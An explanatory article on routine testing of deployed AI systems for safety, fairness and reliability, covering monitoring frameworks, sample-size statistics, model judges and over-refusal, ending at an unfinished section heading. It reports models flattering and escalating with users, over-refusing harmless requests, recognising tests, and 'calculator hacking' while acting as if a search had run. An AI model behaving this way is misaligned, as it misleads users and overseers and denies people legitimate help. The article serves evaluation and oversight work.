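# Routine evaluation of deployed AI systems for safety, fairness and reliability, and whether to publish the results

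## What routine evaluation of a deployed AI system is

Routine evaluation of a deployed AI system is repeated testing of a system that people already use. The tests run on a schedule or after each change, against stated measures. The system may be a chatbot, a program that ranks job applicants, or software that marks suspicious areas on a medical scan. The measures usually concern safety (whether the system causes harm or helps someone else cause it), fairness (whether it works worse for some groups of people than others) or reliability (whether it does its job correctly and goes on doing so).

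Developers commonly test AI models before release and often publish some of the results in a document called a system card. Testing after release is much less established, even though the model, the software around it and its users keep changing. People also disagree about whether to publish the results of such tests.

### The system and the model inside it

A deployed system is an AI model together with its instructions, filters, tools and interface, in real use by people or organisations. Testing the model alone would have missed two faults in Olive, the shopping assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths. Olive runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge quantities of text to produce plausible sentences. In early 2026 shoppers reported that Olive had started talking about its "mother". Uri Gal's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (University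 of Sydney, 2026) explains that the company's comments suggest a cause outside the language model. The lines apparently came from scripts several years old, which an old decision tree brought up whenever a customer typed something that looked like a birth date. Olive also got the prices of basic items wrong, probably because of a problem with its link to the price data. A language model doesn't know today's prices unless the system fetches them from a live database.

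Researchers rarely test the whole system, because doing so is slow. They send their questions through an API, the channel by which one program calls another, and the chatbot's own filters and instructions may be missing there. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods. The researchers had a language model play a user caught up in conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience. They ran 14 such conversations of 20 turns each with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, once through the API and once on the ChatGPT website, where research assistants pasted in the messages by hand. OpenAI's documentation presents the API versions as stand-ins for the website's models, but GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much flattery, escalation and other harmful behaviour per turn through the API as on the website. It also referred the user to outside help 40 times as often on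 the website. With GPT-5 the gap in harmful behaviour was smaller and ran the other way, so testers can't correct for the difference by adjusting all API results in the same direction. The samples were small and the two human graders agreed only moderately, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the pattern held whichever grader the researchers used.

### Testing, monitoring, auditing and reporting incidents

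Pre-deployment evaluation takes place before a system or a new version goes live. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) uses "monitoring" for any type of measurement, continuous or not, once a system is at least partly in operation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report as NIST AI 800-4. Routine evaluation is the part of monitoring in which someone sets the test and the measure of success beforehand, then repeats the test.

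Suppose a supermarket runs a chatbot like Olive. Counting complaints about it is monitoring. Asking it for the prices of the same 200 products every Monday and comparing its answers with the prices charged at the till is routine evaluation. An audit is when an outside firm examines whether the chatbot and the supermarket's checks on it meet a published standard. A shopper who writes in because the chatbot quoted the wrong price for milk is reporting an incident.

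The complaint count is easy to collect, but it is hard to say what it shows. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), evaluators should ask which claim any such number supports, and under which conditions. Few complaints may mean few errors, or that shoppers leave without complaining. An expert whom Rao and colleagues consulted had the same worry about pop-up surveys, which people tend to ignore unless they are unhappy. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the public a standing channel for individual reports and pooling those reports over time to evaluate the system.

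Audits differ from evaluations in purpose and breadth. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a particular target against explicit expectations, with the aim of accountability. An auditor may examine records and staff decisions as well as the software. *Audit Cards* (2025) uses "evaluation" to mean a test run as part of an audit. A single audit can therefore include a test without making that test routine.

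Routine evaluation does not require rerunning every test constantly. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, separates calendar-based review, continuous monitoring, scheduled challenge (an independent retest of the safeguards and of the monitors themselves) and reassessment after particular events. Under this scheme, approval of a system carries an expiry date and a list of conditions that would void it.

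### Two hard cases

A provider can point a model's API name at a newer version without changing the name, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes. This seems to have happened to Kirgis and colleagues, who compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 through the API with an August run of the same 14 conversation starters. In August the model showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour, and in October roughly the reverse. The change was an improvement, but it still made the August result useless as a guide to the October system.

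Whether a test of the new version counts as pre-deployment or routine depends on who runs it. A test by OpenAI before the switch would be a pre-deployment evaluation, but a test by a company that had built a product on that API name would be routine, because the company had released nothing new. A rule to retest "after each change" would not have prompted the company to test, because nobody there knew of the change. Only a test on a fixed schedule could have detected it.

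If the supermarket gives its chatbot's model new instructions and uses it to advise staff on food allergies, it has built a new deployed system, even though the model is unchanged. That system needs its own pre-deployment evaluation, because years of good price checks are very little evidence that its allergy advice will be reliable.

Routine evaluation is harder when users change what they use the system for. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that people had come to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. (OpenAI was also updating the model over the same period, so the example isn't purely one of changing use.) A change in use alone alters no component, so it triggers no retest, and the old test set keeps giving the same passing score. Someone has to notice the new use in logs or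 complaints and write tests for it, so routine evaluation depends on these looser kinds of monitoring to keep testing the right things.

### Why a passed release test goes out of date

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early measurement of a changing model. The researchers put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. The researchers trace part of GPT-4's fall to a weaker tendency to follow prompts asking it to reason step by step. The drop is therefore not a clean measure of lost ability, though that makes little difference to someone relying on the answers.

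Testing each update before release helps, but it can miss faults that appear in use. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The update had done well on the company's stored test questions and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but no release test measured flattery. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance. It monitored the update's behavior in use over the weekend and began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the fault.

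System prompts, the standing instructions an operator places ahead of every conversation, change more often than models do, and far more people can edit them. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 models on the same questions with different system prompts. The prompts mostly changed the models' overall willingness to refuse, and had much less effect on how well they told unsafe requests from safe ones. A deployer who tightens the wording to stop harmful answers should therefore expect more refusals of harmless questions too, and can no longer rely on refusal rates measured before the edit.

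Even a small edit can do damage that a decent set of tests misses. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, limiting the final response to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. The company ran a broader set of tests only after users complained. One of them showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the line four days after shipping it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two other faults from the same spring: a lower default for how long the model reasons, and a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. The API was unaffected, so an outsider testing the model there would not have detected any of these faults.

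Filters and routing raise the same problem. Kirgis and colleagues point out that ChatGPT may pass sensitive conversations to a different model, and that outsiders have no way to test this at scale. An ordinary software update can also change how a system behaves. In January 2024 the delivery firm DPD switched off part of its support chatbot after it swore at a customer and wrote a poem about how bad the company was. According to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*, the firm blamed an update from the day before and said the AI had worked well for years.

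A system can also drift without being edited, meaning that its inputs or behaviour change over time in a way that makes earlier results a poor guide. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists three sources of trouble outside the software: the incoming data may shift, users may adapt to the system's outputs, and unintended uses may appear. The stakes can also change. One expert whom Rao and colleagues heard from said it matters whether a system's users are children, carers or doctors.

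Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". They think periodic review is enough for a company's management and safety culture, which change slowly, but that the settings and behaviour of a live service need continuous automated checks.

### NIST's map of monitoring

NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, is the US government's attempt to organize this area. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop participants' remarks into six categories of monitoring. The categories show how practitioners think about monitoring, not how much of it occurs, because the workshops did not survey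 what companies do.

The categories do not correspond one-to-one with safety, fairness and reliability. The right-hand column below shows one way of matching the two schemes and is not NIST's own.

| NIST category | What it asks | Where the three qualities come in |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Reliability; fairness, if testers split the scores by group |
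| Operational | Is the service steady across its infrastructure? | Reliability: outages and speed |
| Human factors | Are the outputs good, and is the system transparent to people? | Safety: flattery and manipulative design |
| Security | Is it open to attack or misuse? | Safety: misuse and deceptive behaviour |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and guidelines? | Whichever quality the rule covers |
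| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Fairness and safety: harms spread over many people |

Fairness has no row of its own, so an organisation could do some monitoring under all six headings without comparing how the system treats different groups.

Rao and colleagues' main finding is that best practices, validated methods and common terms are all "nascent". Participants said that they lacked standards to monitor against and often could not tell what to measure. They did not agree on how often to test or how monitoring differs from an audit. The study's literature search ended in June 2025, but later work has not settled these questions. *R-BED*, from November 2026, still labels its central procedures as proposals.

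Researchers disagree on what to call a firm that a developer pays to audit its system. Birhane and colleagues call it an "internal" auditor because it has a contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the same firm "external" and uses "third-party" for auditors the company did not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that some people would call the hired firm "third-party" as well. A claim that a system has passed an independent audit therefore means little unless readers know who chose the auditor and who paid.

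### Who can evaluate, and what each can see

A developer knows the most about the model, including its training, its versions and the timing of updates, but much less about what its customers build. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, give the example of the payment company Klarna, whose customer assistant runs on OpenAI's models. A deployer such as Klarna is closer to the people affected and is better placed to notice when the system fails some of them, but it did not train the model and may not learn when it changes. For AI in health care, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides the work between developers, who track drift and stability, and the organisations that adopt a product, which check whether it is safe in their own workflow. Developers and adopters can learn less from each other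 when each organisation's data is not shared.

Outsiders without a contract see roughly what a customer sees, which is why *LLM Spirals of Delusion* had to rely on messages pasted by hand. These outsiders choose their own questions, but Birhane and colleagues note that they struggle to get the information they need and risk retaliation from the company. Outsiders with a contract can see confidential material, but in return, according to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Government bodies can sometimes get access before release. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American institutes found safety problems in models at that stage, which the developers then addressed. Governments' access to a system already in use depends on the law and on what companies agree to show.

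Whether to test a deployed system is a separate question from whether to publish the results. Anthropic's broader tests of Claude Code would have been just as useful for finding the bad instruction if the company had kept them private, because it could remove the instruction itself. Publication matters to people who can neither run the tests nor change the system, such as a hospital choosing between two products or a researcher whose findings are tied to a named model. Someone can consistently want every deployed system tested each month and still think that some of the scores should stay private. Brundage and colleagues take a similar view. They would give the full audit report to company boards and, in some cases, regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else.

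## How a repeated evaluation is carried out

There is no agreed standard for testing deployed systems, but evaluators can take much of their procedure from *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The guidance covers automated tests of what a model can do. It does not cover tests of safeguards or of how a model tends to behave, but most of its steps also apply to those tests.

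### One cycle in order

At the start of each cycle, the organisation chooses a property to measure and a level of failure it will not accept. For example, the supermarket that asks its chatbot for 200 prices every Monday has to decide whether a refusal to quote a price counts as an error, and whether a members' discount price counts as correct. It also needs a limit, say 2% wrong answers. Staff should set the limit before they see any results, or they may pick one that the chatbot already meets. Experts whom Rao and colleagues consulted wanted thresholds of this kind that would trigger a correction or a review.

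Next the staff fix the version of the system and its settings, or at least record them. These include the model's version, the company serving it, the system prompt, the filters, the amount of reasoning the model does and the "temperature", which controls how randomly it picks words. The company matters because the same model can have noticeably different abilities when served by different providers. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make answers fully repeatable, since the way a provider batches requests can still alter them. A supermarket can't prevent changes to a model that belongs to someone else, so it has to record the date and whatever version name the provider reports.

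The evaluators then run the cases. The International Network recommends a small trial run to find bugs, followed by a full run with several attempts at each question. It also warns against adjusting prompts or settings using the same questions that produce the final score, which it calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The Monday check could suffer from a version of this mistake. If staff fix the chatbot by working through the prices it got wrong, next Monday's score will rise even if the chatbot still gets other products' prices wrong as often as before.

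The staff grade the answers by the same rules and with the same grader as last time, because a change of grader can look like a change in the chatbot. They should compare the score with both the fixed limit and the score of the last version they accepted. If they compared it only with the previous week's score, a chatbot that got slightly worse every week would pass every time.

The response to a bad result depends on who ran the test. Dai and colleagues point out that a developer can restore an earlier version and a hospital can change its rules for using a product, while an outside group can only apply public or legal pressure. It makes sense to rerun the test on new cases first if the alarm is mild, but a severe alarm may justify switching the system off before anyone knows the cause.

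Finally, the staff record every input, output and grade, along with the settings and the test's version number, so that they can regrade old answers if the grader turns out to be faulty. They should also read some of the failures, since they can't tell from an average score that the chatbot misread the question or gave the right price in the wrong format.

### Four sources of cases

| Source | What it is good for | What it misses |
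|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Comparing versions on identical questions | New uses, and faults nobody thought of |
| Sampled real conversations | Estimating how often ordinary faults occur | Very rare faults, people whose chats are off limits, and harm after the chat ends |
| User reports | Finding faults nobody thought to test for | Faults that users don't notice or don't report |
| Incidents | Learning about serious harm in the world | Harm that is too small or too spread out to make the news |

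Of the four, only the fixed set uses the same questions every time, so it is the best for detecting a change in the system. But its questions become outdated, and they may leak into a later model's training data and inflate the score.

Real conversations reflect how people currently use a system. Anthropic's tool Clio, for instance, groups Claude chats by topic to find uses the company did not expect. But a transcript doesn't record what the person did next, and a customer who believes a wrong answer looks much like a satisfied one. Rao and colleagues add that Clio can't determine what a user intended by a request.

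Incident databases are the weakest source for evaluating a particular system. Dai and colleagues describe them as mostly collecting news events connected with any AI system. One entry, about New Orleans police using facial-recognition software that the city had banned, describes police conduct and gives no error rate for the software. An expert at the NIST workshops also complained that incidents depend heavily on news coverage.

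### Pooling reports from users

Dai and colleagues propose pooling user reports in a scheme they call "aggregated individual reporting". Each report describes a specific experience with one particular system, and an administrator commits to act when the pooled reports meet some condition. The administrator may be the developer, an organisation that uses the product, or an outside body. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

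Dai and colleagues take as their model VAERS, the US system for reporting side effects of vaccines. Its staff look for side effects that appear unusually often for a given vaccine, rather than trying to resolve each report. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Later analysis of VAERS reports showed that the raised risk was limited to younger men. By contrast, the US consumer finance regulator passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to reply. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from patterns in those complaints, although academics have found worrying ones.

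A hospital system has already used this method on an AI tool that writes up appointments. It collected free-text notes about the tool from clinicians, which revealed types of error that could affect patients' safety and that a general test of writing quality could easily have missed.

The main weakness is that reports don't come from a random sample. Different groups report different problems at different rates, some people don't know that they can report, and others may submit many reports to make a point. People drawn into a delusion by a chatbot are also unlikely to report it, which is a good reason to accept reports from friends and family. If reports of a fault rise from 10 to 40 a week after an update, the fault may have become four times as common, or a newspaper article may have prompted more people to report it. Reports are therefore much more useful for deciding what to test than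 for measuring how often something goes wrong.

A developer that runs the evaluation itself can act on the findings fastest, but its interests may lead it to ignore them or keep them private. Outside evaluation projects often close when their funding ends.

### How many cases are enough

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the international AAIMES Network, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval around that score runs from about 74% to 89%. If testers repeated the test many times with new sets of similar questions, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the model's true rate of correct answers. A second model that scores 87 may therefore be no better.

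When two versions have answered the same 100 questions, testers can learn more by comparing the answers question by question than by comparing total scores. A rise from 83 to 87 correct answers could mean that the new version corrected four errors and made no new ones, or that it corrected fourteen and made ten new ones.

Repeating each question reduces only some of the uncertainty in a score. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its statistical guidance, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose a system scores 83% on 100 questions asked ten times each. If it is always right or always wrong on any given question, the interval for similar questions stays at 74% to 89%, because the uncertainty comes from which questions the testers chose. If every answer is instead an independent draw with an 83% chance of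 being right, the interval narrows to about 81% to 85%. Real systems fall somewhere between. Asking more questions won't remove the uncertainty that comes from the wording of the prompt or the choice of grader.

A perfect record also leaves some uncertainty about the failure rate. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials on average has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without failing, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A system with no failures in 3,000 trials could therefore still have a failure rate near 1 in 1,000. When there are no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives the approximate upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence. If the supermarket's chatbot gets all 200 prices right, the upper bound on its error rate is about 1.5%. A single wrong price raises the bound to about 2.4%, so the Monday check can show with 95% confidence that the chatbot meets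 a 2% limit only if every answer is right.

Detecting a small change takes far more cases. The usual approximation for the number needed per version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, the chance of detecting the change if it is real, at 80%. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes roughly 3,800 cases per version, while detecting a rise from 2% to 20% takes only about 45.

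False alarms become more likely as testers check more measures. If nothing has changed, 20 independent measures checked at the 5% level give at least one false alarm 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Testers can demand stronger evidence from each measure, but they then need more cases. Dividing the 5% among the 20 measures raises the number of cases needed from 3,800 to about 7,300.

Frequent checks also make a false alarm more likely. Checking one measure independently every week at the 5% significance level gives a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. For user reports, Dai and colleagues describe a sequential test that lets the administrator check as reports arrive while limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole period.

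### Grading by people and by models

If each of 20 measures needs 3,800 cases of its own, testers have 76,000 answers to grade for each version. At one answer a minute, grading them takes more than 1,200 hours. This workload helps explain why many testers use a model judge, a language model that grades another system's outputs.

A judge isn't necessary when a short program can check the answers, for example by comparing the chatbot's prices with the prices at the till. But many tasks have no list of correct answers to check against, and Rao and colleagues report that for live data the answers often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive. A hospital may wait months to learn whether a scan showed cancer, and nobody may find out whether a chatbot's advice about a marriage was good. Graders then have to work from written criteria, and two careful graders may disagree about how to apply them.

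Model judges can grade responses well. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared a Claude judge with a human on 185 responses. They agreed on which responses were unsafe with a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two model judges had a lower kappa of 0.67, even though they gave the same label 95% of the time. Only one person did the human grading, so the Claude judge may not agree as closely with other people.

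Model judges do worse when harm is less obvious. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six model judges 356 question-and-answer pairs, then translated the pairs into five more languages. The judges were fairly consistent on violence and crime, but they disagreed sharply on advice in regulated fields such as finance, where Claude Haiku 4.5 differed from the others by calling most of the answers unsafe. In this category, another judge, Command-A, gave the same safety verdict across languages 98.7% of the time, but its score after correcting for chance was only 0.09. A tester who saw only the 98.7% would badly overrate Command-A, because its verdicts matched mainly as a result of calling nearly everything safe.

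Judge errors also push scores in predictable directions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If a system's true accuracy is θ, its average score will be 0.3 + 0.6θ. On average, a system that is right 50% of the time will score 60% and one that is right 90% of the time will score 84%, so a real gain of 10 points will appear as a gain of 6.

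This matters even more when failures are rare. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that process audio, annotators graded 500 responses without seeing the judge's labels. The judge missed only 3 of the 186 unsafe responses but wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and went on to discuss the topic harmlessly. A judge with those error rates would report a true failure rate of 2% as about 15%, and a true 3% as about 16%. Distinguishing them would take about 29,000 cases per version, instead of the 3,800 needed with a judge that made no errors. In a routine safety test, a judge that wrongly flags many safe responses can therefore hide a real change.

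Testers can correct for such errors if people grade a sample of the same answers. With the judge that Lee and colleagues describe, they would subtract 0.3 from the reported score and divide by 0.6. The general formula is:

corrected score = (reported score + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. People have to estimate both, and small samples give poor estimates. With 1,000 answers graded by the judge and another 200 graded by both people and the judge, the interval around a true score of 50% is about 20 points wide. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise found that corrections become unstable when the human-graded sample is small, and that there is no complete remedy when the judge is poor.

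Sometimes it's better not to use a judge model. Lee and colleagues tried seven on a set of human votes comparing chatbot answers, and none beat using the human grades directly. On an easier benchmark, a cheap judge did beat that approach.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same errors on new answers as on the ones people checked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which used 6,442 human-verified examples, found that judges make mistakes when an attack distorts the outputs or when another model writes in a different style. A new version of a deployed system may well write differently, so its measured failure rate can change because the judge's error rate changed. People therefore need to check the judge again after each major update.

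### Tests that models recognise

A good score can also mean that the model recognised the test. Many tests contain tidy exam questions or contrived dilemmas that real users rarely type. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. A talk called *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reported that this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of one training run.

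The obvious remedy is to build tests from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Before release, they cut each conversation off after a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and used a model judge to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they ran the same judge on the new model's real replies and compared the rates of misbehaviour. A company could repeat this second check every week while the system is in use.

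The simulated conversations were much harder to recognise as tests. When asked whether a transcript came from a test, GPT-5.2 answered yes for 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each traditional test and for 5.38% of real conversations. For the simulated conversations, all three of the study's measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently in it, but the gap between traditional tests and real conversations is large enough to cast doubt on traditional test scores as forecasts of behaviour in real use.

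When the rate of a type of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For types of banned content, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It also underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2. The simulation apparently did not reproduce the live system closely enough.

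A sample of real conversations can miss rare harms. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. Testers still need artificial cases for such failures, even though the model may recognise them as tests.

Systems that act through tools are harder to simulate, because giving an unreleased model access to live files could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses, using copies of the original code and records of past responses. When a model was then asked to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Without the code and records, it did so 11.6% of the time.

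A test can still be a fair guide to real use when a model shows signs of recognising it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, compared its test scenarios with real use of Claude Code by the institute's staff. If the task itself makes a model suspicious, the same task should make it suspicious in real use too. Suspicion caused by an artificial setting is a bigger problem. The International Network adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

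### Privacy, cost and how often to test

To build tests from real conversations, a person or a program has to read those conversations. OpenAI's researchers used only chats from people who let the company use their data to improve its models, and automatically removed identifying details first. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and anything with an attached file. These limits protect people's privacy, but the measured rates may not hold for a law firm or a hospital.

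Removing names from logs isn't always enough to protect users' privacy. Rao and colleagues note that timestamps and details of activity could still identify someone, and that tools for detecting personal information mostly missed the sensitive content in sexually explicit chats. Companies can release totals instead of logs, but broad totals may hide which users a fault affects. Promises to business customers may also prevent a company from sharing its logs at all.

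Outsiders can use conversations that people have agreed to make public. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. Estimates based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data, and they correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time. That accuracy is useful to a researcher with no access to private logs, but it is far from enough to settle a close comparison.

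Cost limits how much anyone can test. Experts at NIST's workshops mentioned the cost of computing and human graders and the difficulty of hiring people who know what to measure, and they singled out long tasks by AI agents as expensive. The International Network does not say which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize.

There is also no settled answer on how often to test, but testing only at each new release is probably too infrequent. For the typical kind of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked, rates varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation, but a routine test ought to detect those changes.

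Large changes take fewer cases to detect than small ones, so an evaluator could run a small test daily and a larger one less often. About 45 cases a day could detect a jump in failures from 2% to 20%, with a stricter alarm level because daily testing produces more false alarms. To look for a rise from 2% to 3%, the evaluator could run thousands of cases after each known change and every month or quarter. Small deployers may not have enough traffic for the larger test. A shop whose chatbot has 500 conversations a week would need nearly eight weeks to collect 3,800 conversations, and by then the provider may have changed the model again.

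## Safety: tests of behaviour and counts of harm

Evaluators have two ways to measure whether a deployed system harms people or helps someone else harm them. In a test of behaviour, they present the system with a risky request or situation and grade what it does. In an outcome count, they count how many times people are harmed and divide that number by the amount of use, such as miles driven or conversations held.

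Tests of behaviour and counts of harm can lead to different conclusions about a system's safety. A chatbot might give a tester dangerous instructions that no real user ever asks for, and a driverless car might drive into roadworks without hitting anyone. Published safety figures for chatbots come mostly from tests of behaviour. The best-known count of harm comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company.

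### The usual measures for chatbots

The simplest measure is the rate of disallowed output, meaning the share of risky requests that the chatbot answers in a way its maker's rules forbid. The rate depends heavily on how hard the requests are. OpenAI keeps a standard set and a harder "challenge" set. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI also used difficult requests taken from real use and from people trying to provoke bad answers. A failure rate of 5% on requests like these wouldn't mean 5% of ordinary conversations go wrong.

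Testers also measure resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to defeat a system's safeguards, for example by disguising a forbidden request as fiction. In OpenAI's tests with a set of cyberattack jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, which is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences besides the model's refusals, so the true figure for the whole system could be very different.

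A developer can instead report the worst jailbreak anyone has found. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. This is more reassuring if people searched hard for one.

Refusal rates are much less useful for conversations with users in distress. A chatbot that refuses to talk to a suicidal person may do harm, so graders have to judge whether it responds with care, withholds dangerous details and points the person to help. They also have to read whole conversations, because a reply that looks fine on its own may be the tenth in a row to encourage a bad idea.

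Safety results can also depend on the system prompt. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. It largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat website. A business that uses these models through the API doesn't get that prompt, so it can't assume that the fix applies to its users. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the website's safety instructions than through the API with no system prompt.

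### Wrongful refusals

A wrongful refusal, which developers often call an over-refusal, is a refusal of a harmless request. For example, a system may refuse to tell a nurse which dose of a drug is dangerous, or to tell a programmer how to fix a security hole. Developers can nearly always reduce harmful output by making a system refuse more, so a fall in harmful output means little without the rate of wrongful refusals.

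Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Version A answers 20% of the harmful requests and refuses 1% of the harmless ones. Version B answers 5% of the harmful requests but refuses 8% of the harmless ones.

| | Version A | Version B | A chatbot that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, out of 100 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Harmless requests refused, out of 9,900 | 99 | 792 | 9,900 |

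The developer of version B could truthfully announce a 75% fall in harmful answers. But version B also refuses 693 more harmless requests, about 46 for every harmful answer it prevents. That many refusals may be justified to withhold help with a biological weapon, but it is far too many to prevent a rude joke. The chatbot that refuses everything is useless, yet it has the best safety score of the three.

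A system can give fewer harmful answers without getting better at recognising harm. For example, a chatbot that refused half of all requests at random would halve its harmful answers. This matters in practice for deployers because Gupta and Tanwisuth found that changing the system prompt mostly changes how willing models are to refuse requests in general.

System cards from 2026 show both outcomes. In tests of cyber-related requests in Claude Code, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in both respects on its difficult requests, which is much stronger evidence of progress. The 91.5% figure for jailbreaks doesn't show how Astra treats harmless questions about computer security, so it isn't enough on its own to establish progress.

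Even a published rate of wrongful refusals may leave out the requests that a customer cares about. Anthropic reported very low rates for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in tests covering its usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias and integrity. But Fable 5 refused far more often when outsiders ran it on ordinary benchmarks. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported refusals on about 35% of tasks.

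These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because the outsiders covered different topics and tested the model together with its filters. During Agents' Last Exam, the system flagged some science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and handed the task to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so a tester who read only the answers could have missed the refusal and credited the older model's work to Fable 5. To deal with this, Vals AI published two scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

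Developers sometimes knowingly accept wrongful refusals. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic explained that visible safeguards are easier to work around because users can probe them, so keeping them robust would mean more false alarms until the company improved its filters. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic reduced false alarms below their level at Fable 5's launch, but it still chose a wide safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks. Customers can judge such a choice only if the company reports both the harmless requests and the attacks it blocks.

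### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

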